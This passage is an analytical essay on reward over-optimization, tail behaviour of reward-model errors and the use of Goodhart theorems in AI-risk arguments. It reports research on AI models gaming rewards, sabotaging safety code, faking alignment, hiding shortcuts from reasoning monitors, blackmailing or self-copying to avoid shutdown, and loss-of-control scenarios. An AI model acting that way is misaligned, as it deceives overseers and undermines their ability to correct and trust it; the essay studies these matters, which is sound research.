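Later measurements mostly agree with the 2024 results. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) fitted several standard distributions to reward scores for answers to mathematics problems. For one Skywork reward model's scores of correct answers, a normal distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in 45% of cases, a Student t-distribution, which allows heavier tails, in 44%, and a skewed normal distribution in 65%. The scores differed from a normal distribution mainly by being asymmetric. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) shows two more sets of 5,000 scores whose upper tails resemble that of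 a normal distribution. Zhang and colleagues also found roughly light tails on ordinary prompts, so they had to create heavy-tailed rewards artificially to test their alternative to the KL penalty.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) appears to be an exception because it uses the word "heavy" differently. It estimated tails separately for 500 prompts and found a range from light to heavy. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the paper calls a tail heavy if many answers score close to 1. In its model, the probability of scoring above 0.9 is 0.1^(1/κ), which is 56% for a heavy tail with κ = 4 and 0.01% for a light tail with κ = 0.25. Both distributions stop at 1, so neither is heavy-tailed in the sense that the no-gain theorems require.

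Tail estimates are also easy to get wrong. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) studied the scores that a toxicity classifier gave to text from four language models. The first estimates of the tail index, which is positive for power-law tails and zero for tails like the exponential's, were between 0.9 and 1.2. Those values would indicate an extremely heavy tail, but the scores were probabilities and could not exceed 1. Many scores were clustered just below 1, which distorted the estimates. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds and looked further into the tail, the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0.

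Small samples caused a separate problem. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou's formula requires at least 1,570 scores above the cutoff in each sample to reliably detect a difference of 0.1 between two tails. The top 5% of Kwa and colleagues' 16,000 scores contains only 800. Their reward scores had no upper limit, so the ceiling problem does not affect them. Zhou considers the two sets of results consistent.

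The evidence therefore gives little support to the heavy-tailed premise for open reward models scoring ordinary text. It is much less informative about answers that a base policy gives once in a billion attempts, or about other sources of reward, such as trading profits.

### Declines from a peak

Light tails have not prevented over-optimization. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained summarization models to different divergences from a starting model and asked people to compare their summaries with reference summaries. People liked the summaries better as the divergence grew at first, but liked them less with further optimization, although the reward model kept predicting improvement. At the largest divergences in their figure, people preferred the trained models' summaries to the references less often than they had preferred the starting model's,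 so optimization had caused harm and not just a decline from the peak.

Because human judgements are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as true utility. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by choosing the best of n sampled answers.

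The gold score rose and then fell with both methods. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score closely followed

best of n: d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(α − β·ln d),

where α and β are positive numbers that depend on the proxy and the method. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely improved on chance.

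Gao and colleagues set the starting model's average gold score to 0, so a negative value means harm. Their formulas therefore show how far optimization must continue past the peak before it does harm. For best-of-n selection, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the score returns to 0 at e times the peak's distance, or about 7.4 times its KL divergence.

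Developers can therefore see a substantial decline long before they see any harm. The largest selection in the study took the best of 60,000 answers, a divergence of 10 nats. By the formula, that is enough to cause harm only if the gold score peaked before 2.5 nats, or about the best of 32. These figures assume that the curves keep their shape, which Gao and colleagues tested only over a limited range.

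Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy, so the penalty worked like stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings. They also considered collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model during the run. If α and β stay the same and the distances add across rounds, k equal rounds multiply the distance at which harm begins by k. Because distance is the square root of KL divergence, four rounds would allow 16 times the KL divergence.

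Kwa and colleagues attribute such declines to dependence between error and true utility, because Theorem 4 seems to rule them out otherwise. But that theorem describes only the limit of optimization, and selection by score can temporarily lower average true utility before that limit is reached. Suppose true utility is standard normal, and the error is an independent normal quantity with a standard deviation of 1 for 99% of answers and 20 for the rest. All the tails are light. Answers that score at least 3 have an average true utility of 1.40, but those that score at least 6 average 0.06. At a threshold of 60, the average has risen only to 0.16.

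If errors are independent of true value, selecting by score cannot push true value below its starting level, though true value can still decline from a peak. Harm observed under best-of-n selection therefore rules out independence, and is much stronger evidence of dependence than a decline alone. Results from reinforcement learning are harder to interpret because it only approximates reweighting by score.

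### When wrong answers have more variable scores

Yano and colleagues studied problems whose answers a program can check. True utility is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so average true utility is accuracy. They used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. In 71% of cases, correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers varied more. This is the same pattern as in the earlier example with the noisy band, found here in reward models that people use.

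If both groups of scores are normally distributed, it is possible to calculate when selection starts to do harm. Keep only answers above a threshold. Accuracy among them is higher than it was at the start as long as a correct answer is more likely than a wrong one to pass. The two are equally likely to pass when the threshold is the same number of standard deviations, z, above both averages, which happens at

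z = (average correct score − average wrong score) / (SD of wrong scores − SD of correct scores).

Any stricter threshold lowers accuracy below its starting level. The table applies this to averages that Yano and colleagues report, treating each row as a single problem. RAMO and Skywork are reward models, GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and MATH contains harder ones.

| Reward model and answers | Difference in average score | SD, correct | SD, wrong | Harm begins when fewer pass than |
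|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMO, Llama 3 8B on MATH | 1.1 | 1.41 | 2.07 | 1 in 21 |
| RAMO, Llama 3 8B on GSM8K | 1.2 | 0.70 | 1.18 | 1 in 150 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B, Llama 3 8B on GSM8K | 3.9 | 1.48 | 2.74 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B, Llama 3 8B on MATH | 3.6 | 2.66 | 3.46 | 1 in 300,000 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B, Pythia 12B on MATH | 4.4 | 4.36 | 4.47 | never in practice |

These figures are rough, because problems differ and the real scores are often lopsided. But they show that more variable scores for wrong answers, the same warning sign in each case, can mean harm after mild selection or no harm at any feasible level. Yano and colleagues' results are also mixed. With the smallest Skywork model, accuracy over all problems rose from 32.6% for the best of 32 answers to 37.3% for the best of 8,192. But on the problems where they found reward hacking, accuracy fell from 15.8% to 3.7%.

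That fall is measured from the level at 32 answers, where their tables begin. In their theory, accuracy on such problems eventually goes to zero, which would be harm for any model that sometimes answers correctly. They also propose a rule that estimates the two groups from the scores alone and stops sampling when more answers seem likely to lower accuracy. With the rule, accuracy was 7.9% instead of 3.7%, so it prevented only part of the loss.

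Hsu and colleagues ran similar tests, choosing the best of anywhere from 1 to 1,024 answers. As the number of answers grew, the proxy score kept rising, but accuracy on mathematics and multiple-choice questions first improved and then declined. Quality on general instructions, as judged by a second reward model, followed the same pattern.

The pattern also appears in reinforcement learning with rubrics, where a model grades answers against a list of criteria. In one medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), performance on a separate health benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell to about 28% while the proxy score reached 72%. In a science experiment, performance dropped 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Both declines are measured from the peak rather than from performance before training.

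An average can also hide a problem that is getting worse. *CriticHack* (2026) uses exponential tilting to predict which failures optimization will make more common in robots, and treats the rise in these failures and the later fall in overall performance as one continuum. In the first section's example, padded answers became six times as common at β = 2, even though average true utility rose.

### An experiment that ends below the start

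In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. Their reward ignored correctness and counted citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% before training to 7.2% after, despite a KL penalty.

The model had mostly stopped giving answers. The share of responses with a properly formatted "yes" or "no" fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, with the answer at the end, but the reward kept increasing with length beyond that limit, so the model ran out of room before answering. When it did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6%, although the later figure is based on only about 35 answers.

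How harmful this was depends on the value of saying nothing. Sahoo and Shenk define their true reward as 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a missing answer and −1 for a wrong answer. Before training, 50% of responses were right and 40% wrong, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards, about 7.2% were right and 3.7% wrong, for an average of about 0.03. The harm is much smaller on this scale than on the accuracy scale. If a wrong answer scored −2 instead, the average would have risen from −0.30 to about 0, and the same training would have been an improvement. Clients could reasonably disagree about whether the model got worse, depending on how much they value getting answers and how much they fear bad advice.

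The experiment shows that training against a bad proxy can do harm under a KL penalty. It provides little evidence of how often this happens with ordinary reward models, because Sahoo and Shenk built the proxy to ignore correctness and combined it with a tight length limit.

It also shows how easily people can misread a reported KL divergence. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 33.3% between steps 15 and 45, when the reported divergence was about 0.007. If that were the divergence of whole responses in nats, Pinsker's inequality would allow accuracy to change by at most 6 percentage points, not 17. With so few questions, chance could account for part of the gap. More likely, the reported figure is an average per token, in which case a 200-token response would have a divergence of about 1.4 nats. A developer who mistook the per-token figure for the divergence of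 a whole response would greatly underestimate how much harm the penalty allowed.

### Harm outside the training task

All these experiments measure performance on the training task or something close to it. Learning to exploit a score can also change how a model behaves on other tasks.

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and three other models on more than a thousand examples of an assistant exploiting the way its work would be graded. The tasks were short and harmless, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The trained models then exploited scoring methods in new settings and preferred less knowledgeable graders. GPT-4.1 also behaved in ways unrelated to grading. It fantasized about establishing a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to avoid being shut down. The models learned by imitating examples chosen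 by the researchers. Taylor and colleagues call their evidence preliminary until others test more realistic tasks and training methods.

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an experiment closer to ordinary training. Researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a program early so that the tests appear to pass. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In half of its responses to a simple question about its goals, its reasoning showed that it was pretending to be aligned.

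Standard safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but the misaligned behaviour persisted when it worked as an agent. Three measures helped: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which is called inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but misaligned behaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%.

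Inoculation prompting shows why the equation U = V + X cannot describe this kind of harm. A cheating answer to a programming task gets the same score and is just as useless whether or not the prompt permits cheating, so its proxy reward, true utility and error are unchanged. Yet models trained with and without that permission behaved very differently on other tasks. The difference must have come from something the models learned from cheating, which the equation does not include.

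Exponential tilting also leaves out side effects on questions outside training. The formula treats each question separately, and a question that never comes up in training has no reward to tilt towards. But a neural network uses the same weights for every question, so training on one task can change its answers to another. The KL penalty doesn't guard against this, because developers measure the divergence on training questions. The earlier limits on harm at a given divergence apply only to those questions, so a model could stay close to the base policy on all of them and still behave much worse on others.

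Saving the additive model by counting all later damage as part of an answer's true utility would make V depend on the training method, the prompt and everything else the model had learned. V would then no longer measure how good the answer is.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, links over-optimization to this wider misalignment by arguing that optimization pushes a model towards behaviour the evaluator cannot detect. But if a score ignores some kind of behaviour entirely, tilting makes that behaviour more common only when it tends to accompany something the score rewards. Sabotaging safety research earned the model no reward on its programming tasks. The better explanation is that the network generalized from cheating to other misconduct. This generalization comes from how networks learn and does not follow from the no-gain theorems.

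### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers look for cheating partly by reading a model's written reasoning, so training that changes the reasoning can hide the problem. Google reported an accidental case on October 13, 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

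A developer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty had removed most of the shortcuts. The second figure shows that this would have been too optimistic, but whether the model took fewer shortcuts overall depends on what the percentages measure.

If the percentages are shares of all shortcuts taken, openly discussed shortcuts fell from 88.8% to 63.6% of the total, and their number fell by 61%. The total number of shortcuts must then have fallen by about 46%, even though the number of hidden ones rose by about 77%. If the percentages are instead shares of all tasks, hidden shortcuts rose by 25.2 percentage points, and the total fell only if the model initially discussed shortcuts openly on more than 41% of tasks.

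Hidden shortcuts became more common under either interpretation. Whether the change was harmful overall depends on how much worse a hidden shortcut is than an open one, which a developer can notice and correct. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

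## How the results are used in arguments about AI risk

Papers that cite these theorems use them to support claims of very different strength. Some claim only that a KL penalty can fail. Others claim that optimization is useless or harmful, and one argues that it leads to a loss of human control. The examples below are a small part of the literature, so they can't show how common each use is.

### The penalty and the score

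The weakest claim is the closest to what Kwa and colleagues proved. Zhang and colleagues, who want to replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, restate Theorem 1 correctly and write that the proxy reward can diverge even under a small KL limit. But they use "catastrophic Goodhart" to mean the diverging proxy reward and do not mention true utility. Kwa and colleagues also use the term that way in their introduction, but in their abstract and main text they use it to mean that there is no gain in true utility.

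The two meanings lead to opposite conclusions about selecting the best of n answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this method does not suffer severely from "catastrophic Goodhart", because the average reward grows only as a power of ln n. But the winner is a random draw from the possible answers that score above the runner-up, and the runner-up's score tends to rise as n grows. Theorem 5 therefore implies that if errors are independent of true utility and have a much heavier tail, the winner's average true utility returns to the prior level.

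The guarantee for Rényi divergence also limits only the proxy reward, so it doesn't show that training achieves anything useful. Training does raise true utility when the errors are independent. In the earlier example with normal true utility and a Pareto error, the best policy within an order-2 Rényi limit of 0.01 nats raises average true utility by about 0.08. Under a KL limit of the same size, the optimal policy in the clipped version of that example raises it by about 0.00003.

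Zhang and colleagues also cite Kwa and colleagues for the claim that heavy tails arise in reward-model scores, although both papers report mostly light tails in open reward models.

### From no gain to low reward

Majka and El-Mhamdi summarize the theorem as showing that there is always a policy with very high proxy reward, a small penalty and "low true reward". In Corollary 1, the true reward is "no higher than the base policy", and the result requires light-tailed true utility. Calling the true reward "low" assumes that the base policy is poor. If every answer the base policy could give were equally excellent, any reweighting of those answers would also have high true reward, whatever its proxy reward.

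Majka and El-Mhamdi change the meaning of an earlier result even more. They credit *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* with showing that a heavy-tailed error sends the goal to zero, but in that paper's example the goal only returns to 0.5, its value without optimization. Zero is the lowest possible value in Majka and El-Mhamdi's own model, while in Kwa and colleagues' work it is the prior level. A reader of these papers could easily mistake no gain for total loss.

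The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* defines reward hacking as occurring when optimization favours outputs that maximize the proxy while degrading the true reward, and it attributes a formal version to Skalse and colleagues. Skalse and colleagues proved a weaker claim about most proxies, that the proxy could rise while the true reward fell. Under the survey's definition, a policy that leaves the true reward unchanged would not count as reward hacking.

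Kwa and colleagues suggest that extreme optimization might lower true utility, but they don't derive this from their theorems. They point instead to trade-offs between error and true utility, such as those in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of limited resources.

### The argument in *Take Goodhart Seriously*

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, go much further. They argue that continued optimization of general-purpose AI systems is liable to end in an irreversible loss of control. Their mathematical support comes from El-Mhamdi and Hoang and from Majka and El-Mhamdi. The argument has five premises:

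1. The objective that a trained system pursues always differs from what its developer intended.
2. The error, which is the objective minus the intended goal, probably has a heavier tail than the goal.
3. The strong form of Goodhart's law, in which more optimization lowers the goal, is therefore a plausible default.
4. Optimization for performance and autonomy also produces instrumental goals, which are useful for almost any final goal. Examples are staying in operation and acquiring resources.
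5. A capable enough system with a misaligned goal will resist correction, and people will lose control of it.

Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization because nobody can tell in advance at what point it becomes harmful.

They give two reasons for the first premise. The first is that training never fully achieves its stated objective. They call the opposite belief the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, and they divide the shortfall into three errors. The model may be unable to represent the best solution (approximation error), its training data may differ from the real world (estimation error), and training may stop before it finds the best available solution (optimization error). None of these can be negative, so the assumption fails if any is above zero. Estimation error worries them most because it changes what the system learns to pursue. In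 their example, an image model learns to associate insects with leaves and fails when an insect appears on an unusual background.

The other reason is that no formula fully captures what people want. Preferences are vague, vary between people and are often inconsistent within one person. A reward model learned from human feedback has the same problem and adds learning errors.

This premise is hard to dispute, but it establishes very little. An error can be above zero without being large or favouring bad outcomes. Maier and colleagues themselves recommend stopping training early, which adds optimization error, and restricting a model's capacity, which adds approximation error, as safety measures. Both move the system further from its stated objective.

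### Tail thickness is not enough

Maier and colleagues order the earlier results by how heavy the error's tail is relative to the goal's. When the goal has the heavier tail, optimization stays useful. As the error's tail becomes relatively heavier, optimization becomes useless, then harmful, and may finally send the goal to minus infinity. They acknowledge that the proofs cover only particular distributions, but they think the results suggest that relative tail thickness is the main factor.

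The results don't form a single scale from mild to harmful outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume independence in both their weak and strong cases, so neither takes the goal below its starting level. The harmful cases, in their Theorem 6 and in Majka and El-Mhamdi's model, rely on dependence, and a heavier tail doesn't make the harm worse in Majka and El-Mhamdi's model.

Maier and colleagues also write that avoiding the strong regime requires an error with a thinner tail than the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's weak case with an exponential error is a counterexample, because its error has a thicker tail than the goal, yet the goal levels off instead of declining.

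A simpler example shows that a heavy-tailed error can be harmless. Let the goal G be standard normal and let the proxy be e^G. The error, e^G − G, has a heavy tail and the goal has a light one, so the proposed rule predicts trouble. But the error depends on the goal in a way that makes the proxy rank everything in the same order as the goal, so choosing the highest scores means choosing the best outcomes. The average goal is 2.67 among the top 1% and 4.95 among the top one in a million, and it grows without limit as selection gets stricter.

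Maier and colleagues use this kind of transformation themselves when they convert a loss L, which training minimizes, into a score to maximize, e^(−L). They note that any transformation that preserves the order would do. That is correct for identifying the best model, but the choice of transformation can change the tail. If the loss is minus a normally distributed reward, e^(−L) has a heavy tail even though the reward does not. If the loss can't go below zero, e^(−L) can't exceed 1, so a very large positive error is possible only where the goal is very low. The error for the same selection of models can therefore be light-tailed or heavy-tailed, depending on how someone writes the objective.

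### What omitted features add

Maier and colleagues also make a better argument, but only in a single sentence. They write that if a proxy omits features that matter, optimization will trade arbitrarily large losses in those features for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy. This is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, and it gives a reason to expect high proxy scores to come with bad outcomes.

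Suppose the goal is A + B and the proxy is A alone, so the error is −B. If B is independent of A, selecting for A leaves B at its average, so the goal rises by one unit for each unit of A. This is true even if B has a heavy lower tail, which gives the error a heavy upper tail.

If each extra unit of A reduces B by k units, the goal changes by 1 − k for each unit of A, so optimization lowers it only if k is above 1. Leaving B out of the objective does not guarantee that k is above 1.

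Scarcity can make k grow, as it did in the town with roads and clinics, but the loss becomes arbitrarily large only if the goods compete for the same resources and the one the proxy omits can fall low enough. Maier and colleagues infer the danger from the claim that misspecification is inevitable, but that claim implies neither condition. A proxy that gives a feature slightly too little weight is also misspecified, and that error caused the town almost no loss.

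When the conditions hold, the premise about tails is unnecessary. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* derives a catastrophic outcome with true rewards that always lie between −1 and 1. It cites El-Mhamdi and Hoang only as background on Goodhart's law and doesn't cite Kwa and colleagues.

### From unknown tails to a default of harm

Maier and colleagues say that nobody can know how heavy the error's tail is, because nobody can write down the intended goal. They still think a thin tail is unlikely, because the error can grow along many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. More dimensions usually make an error larger, but they don't necessarily make its tail heavier. For example, the sum of a thousand independent standard normal errors has a standard deviation of about 32, but it is still normal, so its tail is still thin.

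One heavy-tailed dimension can make the whole error heavy-tailed, so more dimensions raise the chance of a heavy tail. However, the omitted features are also part of the goal and can make it heavy-tailed too.

In an online discussion, one of the people who proved the no-gain result gave different reasons for expecting heavy-tailed errors. They said that Goodhart's law often applies in practice, that most metrics work only because people notice when they fail and revise them, and that agents that exploit their rewards often reach very high scores. They also allowed that errors might be smaller if the reward model were as capable as the policy and kept learning from new data. The three reasons are reasonable grounds for suspecting a heavy tail, but they don't establish whether the overrated outcomes are bad.

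Maier and colleagues write in their abstract that, without a mathematical description, the gaps between intention and behaviour are indistinguishable from gaps that lead to Goodhart failures. But they are also indistinguishable from gaps that don't. Another participant in the online discussion drew what seems the more natural conclusion, that without independence one can predict almost nothing and could justify nearly any outcome.

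Uncertainty can still be a good reason for caution. Suppose further optimization has a 99% chance of gaining 1 unit and a 1% chance of losing 1,000. The expected change is about −9, so a developer should stop even though harm is very unlikely. Making this argument requires estimates of how likely and how bad the worst outcome is, but it doesn't require showing that harm is the default.

Uncertainty also makes a limit hard to set. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, but a developer who can't locate the turning point can't tell how large the margin is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is that if the measure and the goal have correlation ρ, keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counter-productive. By this rule, a developer should keep at least the top 49% at a correlation of 0.9. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require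 a correlation of 0.99995.

The rule comes from an approximation for very small errors, and it is much too strict at a correlation of 0.9. The table uses their own model, in which the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is independent, with a density that falls as x^(−3.5).

| Share kept | Average goal |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 49% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.78 |
| 0.1% | 0.63 |

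In this example, keeping the top 1% is slightly better than keeping the top 49%. Neither figure is much evidence about a trained language model, but the gap between the rule and the exact calculation shows that a general formula can locate the turning point poorly even when the distributions are known.

### Instrumental goals and lost control

The case for danger depends mostly on the last two premises, because a system can fail badly at its task without threatening anyone. Maier and colleagues' standard example of Goodhart's law is an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circles endlessly to collect rewards instead of finishing the race. They also mention reasoning models that tampered with a chess environment when they could not beat the opponent fairly. Both agents gained undeserved success, but neither left the world much worse than it would have been without them. Marklund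 and colleagues hold that any meaningful definition of catastrophic performance must require such harm.

Maier and colleagues rely on a separate literature on instrumental goals for the step to loss of control. They argue that systems that keep running and gain resources can reach more high-scoring outcomes, so optimization favours behaviour that protects the system from interference. They cite controlled experiments in which models tried to copy themselves elsewhere, pretended to be aligned or used blackmail to avoid shutdown. They also mention critics who dispute that instrumental goals are inevitable.

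An agent with almost any lasting goal has some reason to avoid shutdown, whether the error in its objective is heavy-tailed or light-tailed, so this part of the argument does not need the strong form of Goodhart's law. It does need an agent that pursues its goal competently over time, and the first premise gives some reason to doubt that training will produce one. If training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, the model may also fail to find or carry out a takeover that the objective would reward. Maier and colleagues think deep learning's bias toward simple solutions leads to general abilities such as planning, but they concede that researchers only partly understand how agency emerges.

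*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* calls for further work on when AI systems with fixed parameters are safe. Developers often stop training a system early and then deploy it with its parameters frozen. Such a system isn't explicitly optimizing an objective during use, although it might behave as if it were.

### Reading the result as a proof of safety

The no-gain result could also mislead people into underestimating the risk. They might reason that if strong optimization at worst returns true utility to its starting level, and the starting model is safe, then optimizing harder is safe too. None of the works discussed here argues this, but the commenter who objected to the word "catastrophic" feared that an AI company might.

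The inference needs a lower limit on true utility, which Corollary 1 doesn't provide. If the errors were independent, there would be such a limit for selection by score, but only for a single score and a single base policy. Maier and colleagues note that developers train general-purpose systems in several stages, each with a different objective, and a later stage can do harm because of what an earlier one selected.

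Suppose true utility V and error X are independent standard normal variables. A developer first keeps the answers for which V + X is at least 3, which raises average true utility from 0 to 1.75. V and X are no longer independent among these answers, because a poor answer needed a large error to pass. A second judge then scores these answers on X alone, which might represent polish, and the developer keeps the top 1%.

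Average true utility falls to about 0.4. Selecting on X at the start would have done no harm, but doing it in the second round removes more than three quarters of the first round's gain. The final answers are still better on average than the original ones.

### A valid argument for catastrophe

An argument from flawed objectives to catastrophe can be valid if it states the premises that the theorems leave out:

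1. Someone deploys a system that can affect the world on a very large scale, including in ways that nobody has checked its objective against.
2. The outcomes within its reach that score highest are far worse than what would happen without it. One possible reason is that the objective omits things people value, and these compete for resources with what it rewards.
3. Training, or the system's own planning, finds a way to such outcomes.
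4. No penalty, cap or other restriction keeps the system from bringing them about.
5. People fail to stop or reverse the damage, because it happens too quickly or because the system hides it or resists them.

The no-gain theorems bear only on the argument's fourth premise. They show that a KL penalty may be ineffective when errors have heavy tails, which removes one reason for confidence in such a penalty but doesn't affect the case for other restrictions. The argument itself doesn't require heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's Theorem 6 bears on the second premise, because it shows that a proxy can correlate almost perfectly with the goal and still favour terrible outcomes. The theorem doesn't make that premise likely, but a mechanism given by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell could, under their assumptions about scarcity.

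All five premises must hold, so moderate doubts about each can make it unlikely that they all do. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five have a 33% chance. If each has a 50% chance, all five have a 3% chance. Suppose that a catastrophe would lose the whole gap between Marklund and colleagues' baseline and orthogonal values, and that the system would otherwise produce no net gain or loss. The expected loss from deploying the system would then be 33% or 3% of that gap, and a developer could reasonably refuse to deploy it even at the lower figure.
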